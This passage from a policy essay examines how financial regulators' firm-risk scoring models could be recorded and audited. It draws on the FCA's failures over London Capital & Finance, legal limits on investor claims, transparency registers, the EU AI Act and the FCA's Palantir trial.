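| Harmed customers | A reply under the regulators' complaints scheme | They can rarely win damages |
| Courts | Documents that bear on a case | They rule on whether a decision was lawful, not on whether it was the best one |
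| Parliament | Public answers from executives | MPs have to know what to ask |
| Auditors | Accounts, files and explanations from staff | They can criticise a decision but not change it |
| The regulator's board | Any internal record | It approved the priorities that shaped the decision |

### Fifteen calls about London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) raised more than £237 million by selling bonds to 11,625 investors, supposedly to lend to small businesses. It went into administration in January 2019. The FCA had authorised LCF for other activities, but issuing the bonds was not a regulated activity. Many investors said they would not have bought them from an unauthorised firm.

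The Treasury ordered an investigation after the chair of the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, raised the matter with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, concluded in the *Gloster Report* (2020) that the FCA had not met its legal objectives in supervising London Capital & Finance (LCF).

The FCA had plenty of warnings about LCF. One person called its contact centre at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns. An official reviewing LCF's application for wider permissions received an anonymous letter alleging fraud but took no action, and later told investigators that such allegations were mainly for the police. The team that checks advertisements wrote about LCF's promotions on six dates between January 2016 and August 2017 and treated each breach separately. LCF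 reported in its own business plan that it had no income from regulated business in 2015 or 2016.

Some call-handlers told callers that the bonds were reputable because the FCA had authorised LCF. The staff who reviewed LCF's documents mostly had no training in spotting fraud in company accounts. The people who finally recognised the danger, in late 2018, worked in other teams and had relevant experience. One of them came across LCF by chance while working on something else, according to the Complaints Commissioner (2022), who reviews complaints about British financial regulators.

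Andrew Bailey, who ran the FCA from 2016 to 2020, told MPs that the red flags were buried among 200,000 calls a year and that the FCA had inherited no system for extracting them, the Jersey Evening Post reported. At that rate, the 15 calls made up about one in every 21,000 the centre received over the same months.

### What a stored risk score would have added

A forecast might well have missed LCF. Its regulatory returns would have shown little or no regulated lending, and perhaps few arrears or complaints, so a model trained on consumer lenders' returns could have given it a low score, or none. A low score on file would have helped the FCA defend its inaction, and might have made supervisors even less curious about the calls.

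A count of fraud allegations per firm, similar to FINRA's count of events at brokerages, would have had a better chance. It would have triaged warnings the FCA already had, without machine learning, as long as call-handlers logged the firm's name and the type of allegation.

If a model had flagged LCF anyway, the record would show when the warning arrived and who received it, but an inquiry would also need other firms' scores. In the earlier example of a regulator with 200 visits a year, the model flagged 25 harmful firms that nobody visited. An inquiry into any of them would find a warning that nobody followed up, because the regulator had sent its examiners to 200 firms with higher scores.

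The firm's place in the ranking would therefore be more informative than its score. If the regulator had paid for 200 visits and the firm ranked 20th but got none, someone should explain why. If it ranked 400th, the supervisors may have done nothing wrong, though the inquiry could still ask why the regulator hadn't paid for more visits.

Gloster didn't attempt this kind of comparison. The FCA argued that it had to prioritise and that her draft gave this too little weight. She replied that its heavy workload did not excuse its failures over LCF, but that it was outside her remit to judge whether its priorities had been right at the time. A stored ranking would let an inquiry examine a regulator's priorities without reconstructing all its work from emails and interviews.

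It would also help investigators avoid hindsight. Gloster says she judged the FCA by what it knew or should have known at the time. To apply that standard to a model, investigators must use the version that was running then. A newer model trained on cases like LCF's would give LCF a high score, but that score would not show what a supervisor could have seen in 2016.

Personal blame is harder to settle. Gloster named executives who were responsible for the areas that failed, but made no finding that any of them was personally culpable. Bailey had asked her to remove the references to individuals' responsibility. The Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021) records her explanation that, to assign blame, she would have had to work out what each person was doing every day and how heavy the workload was. A good decision record would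 contain some of that evidence. If a supervisor had 40 flags to review in two hours, the fault may lie with whoever set the threshold for flags or the staffing level.

The FCA's board treated the failure as collective, cancelling the executive committee's performance-related pay for 2019–20 and ending such pay for later years. The committee of MPs doubted whether the FCA had met the standards of individual accountability it imposes on firms. The FCA already publishes a map of its senior managers' responsibilities, and whoever approves a model's label and threshold should appear on it. Otherwise an inquiry could hold a supervisor responsible for ignoring a flag, but nobody responsible if the threshold was set too high for the model to flag the firm.

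A record of dates would also help to estimate how much a delay cost. Suppose a firm sells £10 million of bonds a month. The model flags it in January, and the regulator stops the sales ten months later, after investors have put in another £100 million. If a visit in January had a 50% chance of stopping the sales at once, the delay led to an expected £50 million of extra investment, part of which investors may recover. The dates and the £100 million would come from records, but the 50% would be a guess unless the regulator had measured how often its visits stop sales. Gloster made no finding on how much of the LCF investors' losses the FCA had caused, though she thought earlier action might have reduced them.

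### Why investors can rarely sue

Investors would seldom win damages from the FCA, even with a clear record that it missed a warning. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 protects the FCA and its staff from claims for damages over anything they do or fail to do in carrying out their functions, unless they act in bad faith or breach the Human Rights Act. Even if a supervisor was careless in ignoring a risk score of 0.9 because she was busy, that would not amount to bad faith.

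Investors can allege misfeasance in public office, which means that an official knowingly or recklessly abused a power. Depositors and liquidators of the collapsed Bank of Credit and Commerce International brought such a claim against the Bank of England in 1993 and abandoned it in 2005. A stored risk score could help show that an official knew of a risk. But knowing that a firm was one of dozens with a 40% chance of failing would be weak evidence of bad faith.

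A court can also review whether a regulator's decision was lawful and order the regulator to decide again. This may help a firm under a restriction, but it is much less useful to investors in a firm that has already collapsed.

There are good reasons to protect the FCA from claims for damages. It leaves thousands of firms unvisited every year, and if each failure among them could lead to a lawsuit, it would probably choose visits to reduce its risk of being sued. Firms' fees fund the FCA, so well-run firms and their customers would end up paying the damages. The drawback is that the people with the strongest reason to investigate a missed warning have little power to obtain the documents.

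Investors in LCF complained instead. The Complaints Commissioner accepted 440 cases, mostly from people the FCA had refused to compensate, though it had made small payments to some of them for delays and administrative mistakes. Parliament separately passed a law in 2021 that let the government repay 80% of eligible investments, up to £68,000 each. The Treasury Committee called LCF one of only three conduct failures that had led to a government compensation scheme. Customers of a smaller firm can't count on the same treatment, because fewer MPs would take an interest.

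### False alarms get less scrutiny

If the FCA restricts a small lender without good reason, Parliament is unlikely to order an inquiry. The lender has a right to reasons and an appeal, but it may not want a public fight with its supervisor. It also can't easily prove that the alarm was false, because the FCA can credit the intervention for the lender's survival.

If regulators face public blame only for missed warnings, they have a reason to intervene too often. In the earlier example, a visit was worth its cost when a firm had at least a 4% chance of causing serious harm. If managers fear an inquiry and treat missed harm as ten times as serious as it is, the threshold falls to 0.4%. Since 1% of all firms in the example cause serious harm, examiners would then visit even some firms that are safer than average.

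MPs could correct some of this by asking about rates as well as scandals. The regulator could publish each year how many firms it visited or restricted after a flag, and at how many it found nothing serious. In the example, 155 of the 200 visits are needless. At £30,000 of staff time per firm, these visits cost harmless firms £4.65 million, while the other 45 visits avert £22.5 million of harm on average. A committee that saw both figures might accept the false alarms, but one that saw only a list of collapsed firms would probably demand more visits.

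### A record that can reconstruct a decision

To answer either kind of complaint, the regulator has to show what it knew and did at the time. Marlow Street's record might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | What someone could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 7, trained on outcomes up to December | Whether this was the approved model |
| Inputs | Arrears of 11%, complaints doubled and cash down, as filed in April | Whether any figure was wrong |
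| Score and rank | 0.31, 48th of 2,000 lenders | Which firms came first |
| Threshold | 0.25, with the name of the manager who approved it | Who chose how many firms to flag |
| What the supervisor saw | The score and its main causes, with 12 other flags waiting | Whether he had a fair chance to judge |
| Reasons | Complaints come from new customers, so the purchased loans don't explain them | Whether the reasoning held up |
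| Action and outcome | Examination, then a four-month halt to lending; no failure within a year | Whether the outcome followed an intervention |

The regulator has to save a copy of the inputs, because databases change. If Marlow Street corrected its April arrears to 9% in June, anyone who reran the model from the live database would get a lower score than the supervisor saw. The regulator also has to keep records for firms it did not flag, because an inquiry into a missed warning may concern one of them. Storage would not cost much. Scoring 35,500 firms every quarter produces 142,000 records a year, which would take up about 230 megabytes at 200 numbers per record.

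Software can fill in most of the fields but not the reasons. When the contact centre referred allegations about LCF to supervisors, a supervisor noted that the concerns were about unregulated activities and concluded, "Considered as within risk tolerance." Gloster quotes the note as an example of weak policy. The note gives a conclusion but no limit that anyone could compare with the facts. If supervisors only had to write "0.18, below threshold", they could easily produce the same kind of note, with a risk score making it look more precise.

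Regulators also need to keep records for years, because an inquiry may examine decisions long after they were made. Gloster's investigation covered events from April 2014 and the government published it in December 2020, so some of the evidence was more than six years old. Data protection, however, favours deleting data sooner. The AFM, the Dutch conduct supervisor, states in its explanation of how it collects data, *Toelichting werkwijze data-uitvragen*, that it keeps data no longer than necessary. An inquiry into a firm seldom needs the names of its borrowers, so a regulator could keep the firm's figures for ten years and delete customers' details much earlier.

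An auditor can test such records without waiting for a scandal. If at least 5% of past scores can't be reproduced from the stored model and inputs, a random sample of 60 scores has at least a 95% chance of including one of them. The sample should cover dismissed flags and firms below the threshold as well as firms that examiners visited.

### Registers, the EU AI Act and national auditors

Public registers describe a tool in general terms, so people can use them to find out that a forecast exists, but not why a regulator examined a particular lender.

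| Arrangement | What it covers | Would it cover a firm-risk model? | Entries by financial supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | One tool per record | It fits the type of tool, but the duty doesn't appear to bind the FCA or Bank of England | None listed for the FCA, Bank of England or Pensions Regulator in June 2026 |
| Dutch algorithm register | One tool per entry | Yes, if the authority takes part | Unclear for the main supervisors |
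| EU AI Act | Mainly high-risk systems | Usually not as high-risk | Registration not normally required |
| National audit | Whatever the auditors choose, including single cases | Yes, if they choose it | Not a register |

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires government departments, and certain public bodies attached to them, to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, from the pilot stage on. The requirement covers tools that score or sort cases and includes effects on organisations, so a model that ranks lenders for examination fits that description well. The policy names neither the FCA, which is a company independent of government, nor the Bank of England, and it only recommends the standard for the wider public sector.

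In June 2026 the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* listed more than 30 organisations, and a GOV.UK index page showed 155 records. The organisations included the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the Food Standards Agency, so inspectorates and regulators can take part. According to a UK government press release, the Department for Business and Trade has published a record of a tool that predicts which companies export goods. The FCA could publish a similar record for a firm-risk model without waiting for a legal duty.

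Even under a legal duty, records take time to appear. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that ministers' agreement did not mean teams would submit records immediately. Without a register, outsiders can make freedom of information requests. The Pensions Regulator's *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) at TPR* (2025) includes a request from July 2025 in which someone asked how the regulator used AI and handled the risks. Such requests work best for people who already suspect that a tool exists.

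Dutch policy is more explicit about forecasts. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that all algorithms with a substantial impact belong in the national register, including automated tools for risk selection. The finance ministry planned to register the eligible algorithms of the tax and customs services in 2025 and those of the benefits office in 2026, according to another document sent to the Tweede Kamer. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, welcomed the register and said entries could be made compulsory, depending on the risk.

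Entries in the Algorithm Register vary in how much they explain. *Credit risk lending limits* describes how the finance ministry calculates the most it can lend to a counterparty such as a bank. The ministry has used the method since 2019 but left the field for an impact assessment empty. A more informative entry, about trading in government bonds, states that the system makes no automated decisions and that changing a parameter takes two people. Neither tool is used to supervise firms. It isn't clear whether the AFM or the Dutch central bank, which supervises banks, has registered any of its own tools.

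The EU AI Act (2024) applies to public authorities as well as companies, but it places its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes scoring people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not ranking banks or brokerages for supervision. The high-risk rules on logging, human oversight and registration therefore usually won't apply to a firm-risk model. Regulators need to take more care with a model that scores individual brokers, because the Act bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. According to the Act's preamble, this ban does not cover tools that estimate the likelihood of fraud by companies from suspicious transactions.

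The EU AI Act generally makes financial supervisors responsible for enforcing its rules on high-risk AI at the banks they oversee. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must therefore keep logs for its supervisor to inspect. The supervisor has no matching duty under the Act for the model it uses to score the bank. The Act does not bind the Financial Conduct Authority, because the UK has left the EU.

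National auditors can find out more than a register shows, because they can open files and test whether a tool works as its owner describes. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all the court's basic requirements, which register entries written by the bodies themselves might not have revealed. In the UK, the National Audit Office audits the FCA's accounts and can examine whether the FCA uses its money well. But auditors choose only a few subjects each year, so a forecasting model could run for a long time before they tested it.

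### What a regulator should keep confidential

Publishing a bank's risk score could cause the failure it predicts. If depositors learned that their bank had a 30% chance of failing, many would withdraw their money, including those who thought the model was probably wrong. British law also restricts what the FCA can reveal of the confidential information it receives from firms. Publishing exact thresholds and inputs would also let firms game the model.

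These are better reasons for limiting or delaying disclosure than for refusing it altogether. Under the British transparency standard, a body that fears gaming should normally publish a broader description instead of nothing, for example by naming the types of data in a model but not each source. After LCF collapsed, the government gave Parliament the Gloster report with "very limited redactions", according to HM Treasury's *Outcome of investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision of LCF* (2020). Disclosure can no longer frighten a firm's depositors once it has collapsed, which is when the public most wants an answer, so most of the case for secrecy no longer applies.

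Besides the outcome, input types and error rates, a regulator could publish the number of visits that follow its forecasts. When it restricts a firm, it could show the firm its own data so that the firm can correct mistakes. Auditors would see everything, including the threshold. If a firm failed and harmed many customers, an independent investigator could open the stored records and publish the parts that explained what happened. Customers would have to trust the auditors in the meantime, but this is a smaller drawback than having nobody outside the regulator able to check its decisions.

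### Palantir's twelve-week trial at the FCA

An outside supplier can make these records harder to obtain. The FCA's trial with Palantir, an American data company, raised this issue publicly in 2026, although the trial tested search across intelligence data rather than forecasts of firm risk.

The FCA's trial with Palantir began on 30 January and was meant to help investigators find information on financial crime across all the regulator's datasets, The Stack reported. The 12-week contract was worth £375,000. The data included case files, reports of suspected wrongdoing and consumer complaints, according to FStech's *Palantir wins FCA contract to analyse sensitive UK data*, which cites The Guardian.

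MPs on the Treasury Committee asked whether Palantir could see confidential information and whether its growing role in the public sector could make it dominant, according to FStech's *FCA defends Palantir deal as MPs raise data concerns*. Reuters' *Britain's FCA defends Palantir contract award before lawmakers* (2026) reported that the FCA said Palantir would not have access to regulatory intelligence. The FCA also said that Palantir could process data only on the FCA's behalf, that the FCA controlled the encryption keys and that all the data stayed in the UK.

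Press reports that the trial covered case files are hard to reconcile with the FCA's assurance about intelligence. Both could be true if Palantir's software searched the files but its staff could not read them. The public would then need to know who could see search results, error logs and support requests, since any of these might contain confidential text. Encryption keys protect stored files, but software generally has to read a file's contents to search it.

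The FCA's replies to MPs also covered blind procurement and the US CLOUD Act. In blind procurement, assessors don't know who the bidders are. This guards against favouritism, but an assessor who doesn't know that a bid comes from Palantir can't consider how much the government already depends on the company. The CLOUD Act can oblige American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad, so keeping the data in Britain only partly protects it.

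Rathi told MPs that he understood their concerns but saw a wider strategic question about big technology companies in public services, the Law Gazette reported. He added that the FCA needed to use data more effectively against financial crime. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, later put the government's deals with Palantir, one such company, at £992 million by October.

Officials had said the trial could lead to wider use of AI at the FCA, according to City AM's *FCA hands Palantir sensitive data in AI crime push*. The law firm TLT went further in *FCA turns to AI to fight fraud*, telling firms they could no longer rely on slow enforcement. The FCA stressed that this was a proof of concept and not an operational AI system. The trial's twelve weeks, counted from 30 January, ended in late April, and the FCA does not appear to have published the results or said whether a longer contract would follow.

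A supplier of forecasts would need stricter terms than a supplier of search tools, because an investigator can judge a document without the tool that found it, but neither a supervisor nor an inquiry six years later can check a score of 0.31 without the model that produced it. The contract should therefore let the regulator keep the logs and a working copy of every version of the model it used, even after the supplier has gone. It should also require the supplier to announce each update before it takes effect, and allow auditors and investigators to rerun old scores. If a supplier refuses because its model is a trade secret, the regulator would do better with a logistic regression that its own staff can store and rerun.
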